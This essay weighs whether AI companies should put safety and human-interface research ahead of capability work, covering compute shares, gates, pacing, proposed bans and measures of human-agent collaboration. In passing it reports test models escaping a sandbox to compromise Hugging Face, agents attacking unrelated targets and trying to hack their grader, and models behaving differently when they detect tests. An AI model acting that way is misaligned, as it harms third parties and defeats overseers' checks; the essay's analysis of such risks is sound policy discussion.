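# Should AI companies put safety research and human-interface design before capability and deployment?

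## What putting safety and interface work first would mean

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some of their money, staff and computing power goes to making models more capable, some to making them safer or easier for people to understand and correct, and much to keeping the product running for customers. Critics of the industry, and lately some of its own executives, argue that safety should come first. Others argue for putting human-interface design first. What either priority would require of a company depends on what the work involves and what "first" means.

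### What a frontier company spends its resources on

AI developers use large fleets of specialised chips to do research, train models and run those models in products, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. The computing power these chips provide, called compute, is often counted in hours of chip use. Companies are short of it, so chip time used for one purpose leaves less for the others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing described customer demand exceeding the compute available.

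An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers, using huge quantities of text and practice tasks, until the outputs improve. The final training run, which produces the released model, follows a long period in which researchers try ideas at small scale, generate artificial data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for two smaller Chinese companies. Most of this activity is capability research, meaning work intended to make models do more or do it better. A rule that covered only final training runs would miss most of it.

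Deployment means putting a trained model to use. External deployment serves customers, and it took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Internal deployment is the company's own use, which has changed quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat windows. Anthropic (2026) noted in revising that policy that by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and take many steps on their own. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task in this way, through a series of actions with tools. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

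Those agents make deployment hard to separate from capability research, because an agent that writes training code for the next model is doing capability research while deployed internally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing a growing share of AI development to such systems. A model used internally can also do damage before any customer uses it.

### Safety research and human-interface research

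Safety research aims to make models behave as intended, to detect when they do not, and to limit misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives several examples. Engineers build classifiers that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, such as help with making a biological weapon. Staff also red-team the company's own safeguards, which means attacking them to find "jailbreaks", inputs that get round them. Other researchers carry out alignment assessments, which examine a model's habits, including any tendency to deceive. These assessments draw partly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

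Human-interface research studies and designs how people instruct, understand, check, correct and stop AI systems, and examines how using those systems affects people. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay listed its tasks in Stanford HAI's *Smart Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (2019): new metaphors to do for AI what the desktop and its windows did for personal computers, reusable design patterns, guidelines for when to apply them, and ways to evaluate whether an interface works. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, catalogues the failures that such work tries to prevent. These include overreliance, where people accept wrong or unchecked outputs, and the loss of situation awareness, where people no longer grasp what a system is doing and what it will do next.

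A team might ask programmers to review an agent's code, show half of them a list of the tests the agent skipped, and count the faults each group misses. It might measure how long people take to stop an agent partway through a batch of payments, and check whether they can undo the payments already made. Or it might follow users for several months to find out whether a sycophantic model, one that flatters them at the expense of the truth, changes their decisions.

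Supervising agents depends on both safety research and interface research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic uses one automated monitor to screen each action before an agent carries it out and another to review the record afterwards, and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Building a monitor that picks out the right 50 is safety research. Interface research covers what reviewers see, how long they have to decide, and whether repeated false alarms have dulled their attention. A failure in either lets the bad case through. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda for safety, comes with a companion report on agents whose principles include interruptibility, legibility and human oversight, all of which require a person to supervise the agent.

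Elsewhere the fields have little to do with each other. A good interface doesn't stop a thief from copying a model, and a perfectly obedient chatbot may still leave a student unable to write an essay alone. The methods also differ, since safety researchers mostly run tests on models and interface researchers mostly run experiments on people. The two fields need different resources as well. Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of its safety effort because some of that research depends on human expertise. Compute is an even worse measure of interface work, which needs designers, volunteers and time but hardly any chips. One can therefore accept the case for putting safety research first and reject the case for putting interface research first, or the reverse.

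### A larger share, a gate or a slower pace

People who want safety "first" may want it to get a larger share of the company's resources, perhaps through a minimum safety share, a rule that at least a stated fraction of money, staff or compute goes to safety research. They may want a safety gate, a condition that the company must meet before it trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. Or they may want pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the rate at which capabilities advance, though without halting training or technical progress.

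An imaginary company with 100 units of compute illustrates the differences. Its starting allocation is loosely based on a sample breakdown in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies publish such breakdowns about every two weeks. Compute used by internal agents is counted under the kind of research they are helping with.

| Use of compute | At the start | 15% safety share | Gate on release | Slower pace |
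|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 | 53 | 64 | 20 |
| Safety research | 4 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Interface research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filters against misuse | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Serving customers | 22 | 22 | 22 | 66 |
| Idle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under a minimum safety share of 15%, the company moves 11 units from capability to safety, which nearly quadruples safety research. But if the company doubles its compute the next year and keeps the same proportions, it will have 30 units for safety and 106 for capability. That is about two thirds more capability compute than the 64 units it started with, so it will probably be advancing faster than before the rule. The company could also still release a model that failed every safety test. And it could have met the minimum by serving fewer customers, without taking any compute from capability research.

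A gate might not change the allocation in the table. Anthropic's original policy used if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, for instance in biology relevant to weapons. Suppose the imaginary company's new model crosses such a line. The company holds the release until its filters can withstand attack, but keeps using its 64 units to train the successor, because this gate applies only to customer release. A gate on internal use or further training would constrain the company far more. If the model passes the test on the first attempt, the gate has almost no effect, and safety research gets no extra units.

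In the table, pacing cuts capability research to 20 units, and the imaginary company gives all 44 freed units to customers. In Dean and Larsen's own pair of examples, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers receive 51%. The imaginary company's safety researchers have more time before the next model arrives, but no more compute than before. That may satisfy someone who worries about the next, more powerful model. But deployment has tripled while interface research still gets one unit, which gives anyone worried about what present models do to their users reason to be alarmed. A stricter version would be a temporary pause on capability gains, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models.

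That single unit of interface research stays the same in every column. A rule about safety doesn't change it, so anyone who wants interface work first has to ask for that separately, such as through a budget for user studies or a rule that keeps an agent off the market until ordinary people have shown that they can stop it.

The figures also depend on how the work is classified. Safety research can also make a model more capable (a capability side effect). Dean and Larsen would count any compute that improves capabilities as capability compute, even if it also helps safety, though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Anthropic, which put safety at about 6% of its research compute in a sample week, classed work as capability if it served both aims equally. If 6 of the imaginary company's 64 capability units were mixed in this way, relabelling them would raise its safety research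 from 4 units to 10 without changing the work itself.

### What a company owes and what the law should require

Whether a company should put safety first on its own is a separate question from whether the law should require every company to do so. Anthropic's policy now separates the two. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others alongside what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to promise the longer, industry-wide list alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei's essay makes a similar division. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators access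 like an employee's, while common limits on the speed of progress would need other companies and, for some steps, governments. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was outlining legislation that would include both evaluators and pacing.

In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Yet in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and President Trump rejected new rules altogether.

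People can combine these positions more freely than the debate suggests. Someone might think a company should give 15 units to safety but oppose a law requiring it, because companies would relabel their work and the right number would soon change. Someone else might want a law that slows every company, but not blame one for keeping up with its rivals until the law passes. If the point about rivals is right, it weakens the case for restraint by a single company but strengthens the case for a rule that binds them all.

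### Where the sides part

The case for putting safety first depends largely on whether safety lags behind capability. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, found that many safeguards are improving but risk management is still fallible, partly because some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, which supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A sceptic can fairly answer that slow measurement doesn't prove danger, and that safeguards would improve each year if safety were keeping up.

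Even if safety does lag, more resources might not help. Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a forecast, and he heads a company with a stake in the question. His argument supports slowing down now, but it also implies that if safety research needs capable models to study, it depends partly on capability research. Eleven more units of compute would also do little for a team that is short of people or ideas.

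Restraint also has drawbacks. Delay harms people who need the benefits of AI soon, and a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. Amodei, who favours slowing down, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The drawbacks depend on what "first" means. A safety share takes a known amount of resources every year, while a gate has little effect until a model fails it. Pacing most affects people waiting for the next model, though today's customers may even get better service.

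The last dispute is over whether outsiders could tell that a company had kept to its priority. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic accounting, but they hope stronger auditing would hold the error to about 6%. In the imaginary company, an error of six units would exceed the entire safety research budget. Gates are also hard to check. Anthropic found that its models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to say for certain whether they had crossed it, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the company's new public reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Interface research hardly shows up in compute accounts, so an auditor would have to count staff and studies, or test whether users can catch the product's mistakes.

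## The case for funding safety research first

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research behind today's AI, and their co-authors included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The group released a first version in October 2023, a week before a British summit on AI safety, as Mukherjee reported for Reuters in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023). The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

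### What the third was for

The money was to cover nine areas of research. Five need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI. Researchers would have to learn how to check models that can produce false but convincing answers, keep models predictable in unfamiliar situations, and understand what happens inside them. They would also have to reduce bias, take account of the many populations that AI affects, and prepare for failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a model taking control of the signal that rewards it during training. The other four areas would help governments and the public manage the remaining risk: tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model tends to use them, assessments of the danger to society, and defences against attacks that use AI.

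The nine research areas cover more than controlling how models behave. A company could spend a third of its budget on controlling its own models and still neglect the work on bias and on society's defences. None of the nine areas includes research on how ordinary people understand and correct AI systems.

Bengio and Hinton's group gave several reasons for spending so much. They cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They thought that training bigger models would not solve these safety problems, and that more effort might well bring progress because so few people had worked on many of them. They also thought that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

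These reasons support a large increase, but they could as easily justify a fifth or a half as a third. The group described the sum as comparable to spending on capabilities, which suggests they wanted rough parity, but they offered no calculation. Their count of publications is also weak evidence of how companies divide their budgets, because universities publish a great deal of AI research and companies keep much of theirs private.

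### Safety work takes time

Money is only part of the case, since a well-funded safety team can still finish too late. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. It distinguishes three things a civilisation needs in order to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

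Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition in a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight that shows where it is, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. A bigger research budget can pay for better safety techniques and risk evaluation, but it can't make anyone hold back on capabilities.

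In the same model, each company has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful system it could build safely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's frontier is at 10 and its safety range reaches 12. If its capabilities rise by 3 a year and its safety range by 1, the company will leave the range after one year. Doubling the rate of safety progress postpones that to two years, and halving the rate of capability progress postpones it to four. If the company does both, its margin of safety grows.

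The argument that safety needs time, which Carlsmith develops in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), comes down to this:

1. Each more powerful generation of models needs new safety work.
2. That work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it.
3. Companies are raising capabilities faster than researchers can finish the work.
4. A company that outruns its safety work may cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
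5. So companies should speed up safety work, slow down capability work, or both.

Carlsmith thinks many opponents of restraint never face this reasoning. He writes that if they admit humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still refuse to prepare for it, then "our plan is to die" in the scenarios where survival requires slowing down.

The evidence that companies are already going too fast comes largely from 2026. Amodei says he changed his mind in September because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and because of an accident at OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm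 of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. But the economic damage at Hugging Face was minimal, and the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is Amodei's forecast. It is also unclear how many of these break-ins more research would have prevented. Meta blamed a testing mistake that had given its model internet access, and a company can fix that kind of mistake with more careful engineering.

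A critic can also deny that safety work falls behind as models improve. Bengio and Hinton's group conceded that some aspects of robustness get better as models grow, although others stay the same or get worse. Anyone who finds it fanciful that people could lose control of AI will reject the premise about irreversible catastrophe. In this essay, Carlsmith takes that danger seriously from the start and considers what follows, without trying to persuade such readers.

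Even people who fear advanced AI have a reason to limit delay. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would greatly lengthen human lives. People it would have saved die during each year of waiting, so Bostrom concludes that people alive today should want a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith uses rougher numbers. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of some other catastrophe ending civilisation at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith finds a reduction of that size easy to believe for the first few years of delay, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom puts the yearly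 risk of death at 2.5%, which means a delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more to be worthwhile. Whether it would depends on how fast safety research lowers that risk, which neither of them has measured.

### Who bears the harm and who pays for the research

Even a company that accepts the argument about time may have little commercial reason to act on it. It pays the whole cost of its precautions, but if something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on other people. Economists call such harm an externality. A company that weighs only its own costs and losses will therefore skip some precautions that are worth taking for society as a whole.

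Suppose an AI company could spend $200 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $10 billion. On average, the precaution is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the company, so the company won't take it. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small-scale example of this problem, since the models belonged to one company and the compromised systems to another.

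The argument is weakest where it assumes that only outsiders bear the harm, because courts, insurers and angry customers can make companies pay for some of it. Bengio and Hinton's group wanted governments to hold companies legally responsible for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and Mukherjee notes that some companies complained of disproportionate liability. If the law made companies pay in full, they would have their own reasons to spend on prevention, and the case for imposing a fixed share would be weaker.

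No court could hold a company liable for destroying civilisation, because nobody would be left to sue it. Its managers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but it doesn't make them value everyone else's life as they value their own. The case for funding safety research first is therefore strongest for rare and enormous harms, and weakest for everyday faults, which a company already has good reason to fix because they drive customers away.

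Safety research also has a free-rider problem. If one company publishes a way to detect deception in a model, for example, its rivals can use the method without paying for it. Each company would therefore prefer that another fund the research, so companies as a group will do too little of it. Suppose that a study costs $30 million and that five companies would each gain $10 million from it. Together they would gain $50 million, but no company would pay for the study alone.

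Carlsmith calls safety research a public good for this reason. He points out that a company could drop out of the race to build the most powerful models and still supply safety research to everyone. It would have more resources for that research, but it would no longer be working at the frontier.

In his November essay, Amodei presents the spread of safety methods as an advantage of his strategy. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic improves the whole industry by developing safety techniques and publishing them. He says that good practices also attract staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he's right, a company gets back part of what it spends on safety, and free-riding is less of a problem than in the simple example.

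His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which bears mainly on practices that job candidates can see and admire. An obscure result about how to test models may not attract any of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so raising other companies to it does little to make up for speeding up the race.

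Amodei doesn't think the market will pay for enough safety work. In a January 2026 passage quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes on *The Adolescence of Technology*, he grants that research on how to steer models has some commercial benefits, but he expects competition to make it increasingly hard to focus on the dangers of autonomous AI. He proposes legislation that would either restrain companies directly or give them a reason to do the research.

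Free-riding is an argument for sharing the cost of safety research, but not necessarily for each company to spend more on its own laboratory. Companies could pay into a common fund, or governments could pay. Bengio and Hinton's group addressed its request to public funders as well as companies, and suggested prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

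The arguments so far assume that more research would make AI safer. If it wouldn't, it hardly matters that companies have too little time for it or too little reason to pay for it. Bengio and Hinton's group wrote that some of the problems might need breakthroughs, and that they did not know whether technical work could solve them in time.

### From a larger share to a different kind of AI

How confident people are in that premise partly explains what they ask for. Those who expect research to pay off, given enough money, can accept a minimum share of funding, while those who think it mostly needs time also want companies to slow down.

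Shifting a large share of resources to safety would also slow capability progress. In the online discussion *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, one contributor estimates that if companies gave half their compute and researchers to safety for two years, around the time AI can do all of AI research, capability progress would slow by roughly one year. By the same reasoning, a company that moved a third of its research effort from capability to safety would lose about one year of progress in every three, unless it bought more chips to compensate.

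Under a gate, a company has to show evidence of safety rather than put in a fixed amount of effort. Carlsmith thinks a private company that is going to run a real risk of killing everyone should have to argue for the safety of its plans in at least as much detail as the builders of nuclear plants and airliners do. He thinks it should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards. He would repeat the check at each new level of capability, because a single long pause makes sense only if researchers can solve the problem once and for all. He also warns against demanding something like a mathematical proof of safety, since waiting is also dangerous.

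Amodei's pacing plan goes further in one respect, because it would limit the speed of progress across the industry. Its three steps are, in order, outside evaluators, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the extra time for more careful operations, alignment and interpretability research, and longer testing. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

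Some researchers would rather change what companies build, because testing has a weakness. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a model that passes may still behave differently in slightly different conditions, or may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. These researchers think it would be better to choose a design that gives the model no reason to misbehave. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could also use it to check the plans of AI agents.

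Stuart Russell proposes a different design in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His machines would aim to satisfy human preferences but would remain uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine might estimate a 60% chance that its plan will bring its owner 10 units of benefit and a 40% chance that it will do 10 units of harm. Going ahead would be worth 2 units on average. Letting the owner decide would be worth 6, because the owner would approve a good plan and switch the machine off if the plan were bad. So the machine has a reason to accept being switched off. It loses that reason if it becomes certain of what its owner wants, and the figure of 6 assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one.

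Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, wants companies to give up systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once, and to build "tool AI" instead. He hopes such tools could deliver much of what people want from more dangerous systems. Carlsmith agrees there may be many useful designs like this but suspects people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes. Agents already do much of the work inside the leading companies, and a company that gave them up would feel the loss immediately.

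### Why some people want a ban

Others think no budget or design rule is enough and want superintelligence banned. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban it permanently in the United States and to pause other advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their definition of superintelligence covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains and any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

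Supporters of a ban object that a safety share leaves the company free to build the dangerous thing with the rest of the money. In remarks quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where a driver has to brake and not just ease off the accelerator. He doesn't trust the companies to brake by themselves. According to MeriTalk, his office told reporters that major AI companies had said they would pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. Some people in the industry share his alarm. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

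The most pessimistic supporters doubt that safety research can succeed yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that even today's most brilliant people are not clever enough to make superintelligence safe. As Carlsmith describes it, their alternative is to stop AI development, use the time to enhance human intelligence, and leave the problem to the enhanced researchers. On this view, a larger budget for technical safety work would achieve very little, and campaigners should put nearly all their effort into a ban.

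Amodei thinks a stop is neither feasible nor desirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be made safe. Carlsmith is more sympathetic. He favours preparing to restrain AI and expects that humanity will need some restraint to survive if the technical problem is hard. But he thinks giving up technical work would be a serious mistake, mainly because a pause might not last long enough for the alternative to succeed.

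Governments can monitor large data centres fairly easily, but not research into better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and he thinks a large group of countries could probably keep a pause effective for at least a few years. They might need surveillance that would be frightening in itself to be confident of stopping secret research for decades.

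Enhancing human brains, by contrast, would probably take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, apply them, and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. If a ban lasts only a few years, the best use of that time is safety research on actual AI systems, much of it done by AI. If there is no ban, technical work may be most of what people can do. Carlsmith accepts that anyone who is very sure that only a ban lasting decades can save humanity should concentrate on getting one, but he doesn't think anyone should be that sure.

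## The case for human-interface research first

Specialists in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have different priorities from Bengio and Hinton's group. They argue that as models improve, the value and safety of AI depend more on whether people can tell a model what they want, check what it has done and stop it in time than on what it can do alone. If they are right, companies are putting most of their effort into what models can do alone, where extra effort brings less and less.

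### An old argument for partnership

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. One comparison took several hours of calculation, after which he saw the answer in seconds. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed that computers take over this routine work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. He contrasted this partnership with systems whose designers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left people to do whatever the machine couldn't.

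Licklider granted that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking, and wrote that the partnership between people and computers might last 10 years or 500. Anyone who makes his argument today has to judge how much of that time is left.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so that a design can be high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure itself, but it previews the picture and lets the user tap a different spot. Shneiderman rejects the trade-off engineers long assumed, in which a machine must leave its user with less control if it does more. An influential 1978 scale reflected this assumption, with ten levels from full human control to full automation.

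Shneiderman's hospital example covers all four combinations of high and low automation and human control. A plain morphine drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that works out doses from body sensors has more automation, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses, gives control with little automation. Shneiderman favours a design in which the patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a safe dose, and staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps for trouble.

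He thinks some devices should limit human control. Airbags have to fire before anyone could intervene, and safety locks stop people from making deadly mistakes. But he blames excessive automation for the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it and Boeing didn't train pilots to override it.

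Cameras are an easy case because the user can see at once whether the machine got it right, while someone who receives 2,000 lines of code from an AI agent cannot. Shneiderman admits that designers lack objective measures of control and autonomy, and that people lose skill and attention when a machine does most of the work. His examples show that some products can combine high automation with high control, but not that every product can.

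### Landay's case for original research

In a 2019 essay for Stanford HAI, James Landay used the history of computing to argue for new research on interfaces. Mainframe computers grew more powerful in the mid-20th century, but their users still had to submit a program, wait for the result, and start again if it was wrong. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart demonstrated a responsive screen that people controlled with a mouse. Researchers at Xerox added icons and richer graphics, and in the 1980s Apple and Microsoft brought the result to the public. Landay thinks AI needs an equally original change, and that adding a layer of intelligence to existing software won't provide it.

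Later events only partly support him. One of his examples was a shopper who points at a rug and asks a voice assistant what another like it would cost. Today's models can handle such a request, mostly because they are more capable. Yet people still do much of their work with AI by typing into a box. Meredith Ringel Morris (2024) of Google DeepMind, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, called this a poor interface that developers should phase out as quickly as possible.

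*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why typing instructions is harder than it looks. Designers have long distinguished a "gulf of execution", where users can't work out how to make a system do what they want, from a "gulf of evaluation", where they can't interpret what it did. Language models add a "gulf of envisioning" between what users intend and what they put into words. People leave out details the model needs. A chat window also shows only one answer, with no sign that the same question might have produced a different one.

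Research on users can also change what a team decides to build. The designers of GPTCoach, an AI fitness coach, interviewed health experts before building it and learned that good coaches hold back their advice and help clients find their own goals. They designed the system to do the same, rather than take the more obvious approach of handing out advice based on someone's health data. Experts who later reviewed the transcripts judged its conversational strategies neutral or consistent with this method more than 93% of the time, though they also found gaps compared with skilled human coaches. These ratings of how the system talked don't show whether anyone exercised more.

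### Four measures of working with an agent

The most detailed recent case for putting people first concerns agents that write software. In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that their field is fixated on what agents can do unaided. Several of them helped build the autonomous coding tests they now find too narrow. They propose four measures of how well a person and an agent work together. In simplified notation, "sim" is a score for how similar two things are, and E is the average over many cases.

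| Dimension | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | sim(z, z′) | How closely the agent's understanding of the task, z′, matches what the user meant, z |
| Steerability | E[sim(t, t′)] | How closely the agent's steps after a user intervenes, t, match the steps the user wanted, t′ |
| Verifiability | E[A(s, y)] | How well the user's verdict on the output, s, agrees with the correct verdict, y |
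| Adaptability | E[P(k) − P(0)] | How much the agent's performance, P, has improved after k sessions |

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to add discount codes to a website. The agent is well aligned if it works out, or asks, whether customers may combine two codes. It is steerable if, when it starts to rebuild the payment page and the shopkeeper tells it to leave that page alone, it does so and carries on with the rest of the job. Its work is verifiable if the shopkeeper can tell that the finished codes work. The agent has adapted if it remembers next month that the payment page is off limits and does better work as a result.

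In the formula for verifiability, A measures agreement. In the simplest version, A is 1 when the person's verdict is correct and 0 when it isn't, so verifiability is the share of outputs the person judges correctly. A more capable agent can lower that share. In the invented example below, each agent does 100 tasks, and the reviewer never rejects correct work.

| | Older agent | Newer agent | Near-perfect agent |
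|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer catches | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Verifiability | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The newer agent makes half as many mistakes as the older one, but its code is longer and more complex, so the reviewer catches only four in ten mistakes. As a result, three times as many mistakes reach customers as before. The reviewer would have to catch eight in ten to keep that number from rising.

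The measure has a weakness, at least when A is simple accuracy. The near-perfect agent's reviewer approves everything without reading it and still scores 0.99, because there are almost no errors to catch. Testing whether the checking works also requires measuring the share of errors that people catch. The same column helps opponents of interface research, since a sufficiently reliable agent lets few errors through even when nobody checks. The case for interface research then has to rest on how much damage the remaining errors do.

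Wang and colleagues found some evidence that agents' work is getting harder to check. They compared agents' successful solutions to problems from real software projects with the solutions human programmers had written. For every model, more than 15% of the successful solutions were over one and a half times as long as the human's. Models that solved more problems did not write noticeably more concise code, and newer models tended to write longer solutions. Two AI models used as judges both classified more than half of the successful solutions as behaving differently from the human's in some way, although the solutions had passed all the tests.

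A different solution isn't necessarily wrong, and the judges were small, cheap models. The study also compared the code without counting how many faults people missed when reviewing it, so the drop in the reviewer's success in the example is still a plausible guess.

Automatic tests solve only part of this problem. Developers rarely write tests before they turn to an AI tool, so the agent usually writes both the code and the tests, and the same misunderstanding can end up in both. The user has to check whether the tests capture what the job required, which may take as much thought as checking the code. Wang and colleagues would rather have agents choose evidence to suit the task and the user, such as a preview of a web page or a short account of how a data program handled missing values.

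### Stanford's advice to companies

In June 2026 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI presented a broader version of the argument to businesses. In *Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ziems and colleagues (2026) predict that as the leading models become more alike, companies will compete on how well their products fit the way people work. They claim interaction design may bring greater returns than incremental improvements to the model. They advise companies to judge AI by field trials and long-term studies of productivity, skill and well-being, and to make someone accountable for the results.

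The claim about returns is weaker than it first sounds, because Zhao and colleagues don't estimate what a company gains from spending a million dollars on design rather than training. They also compare design only with small gains in capability, so a company that expects a large jump from its next model could agree with them and still put the model first. The survey they base their advice on cites a 2025 field experiment in which software developers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without. That result supports their warning that high test scores don't guarantee useful products, but the tools have improved a great deal since.

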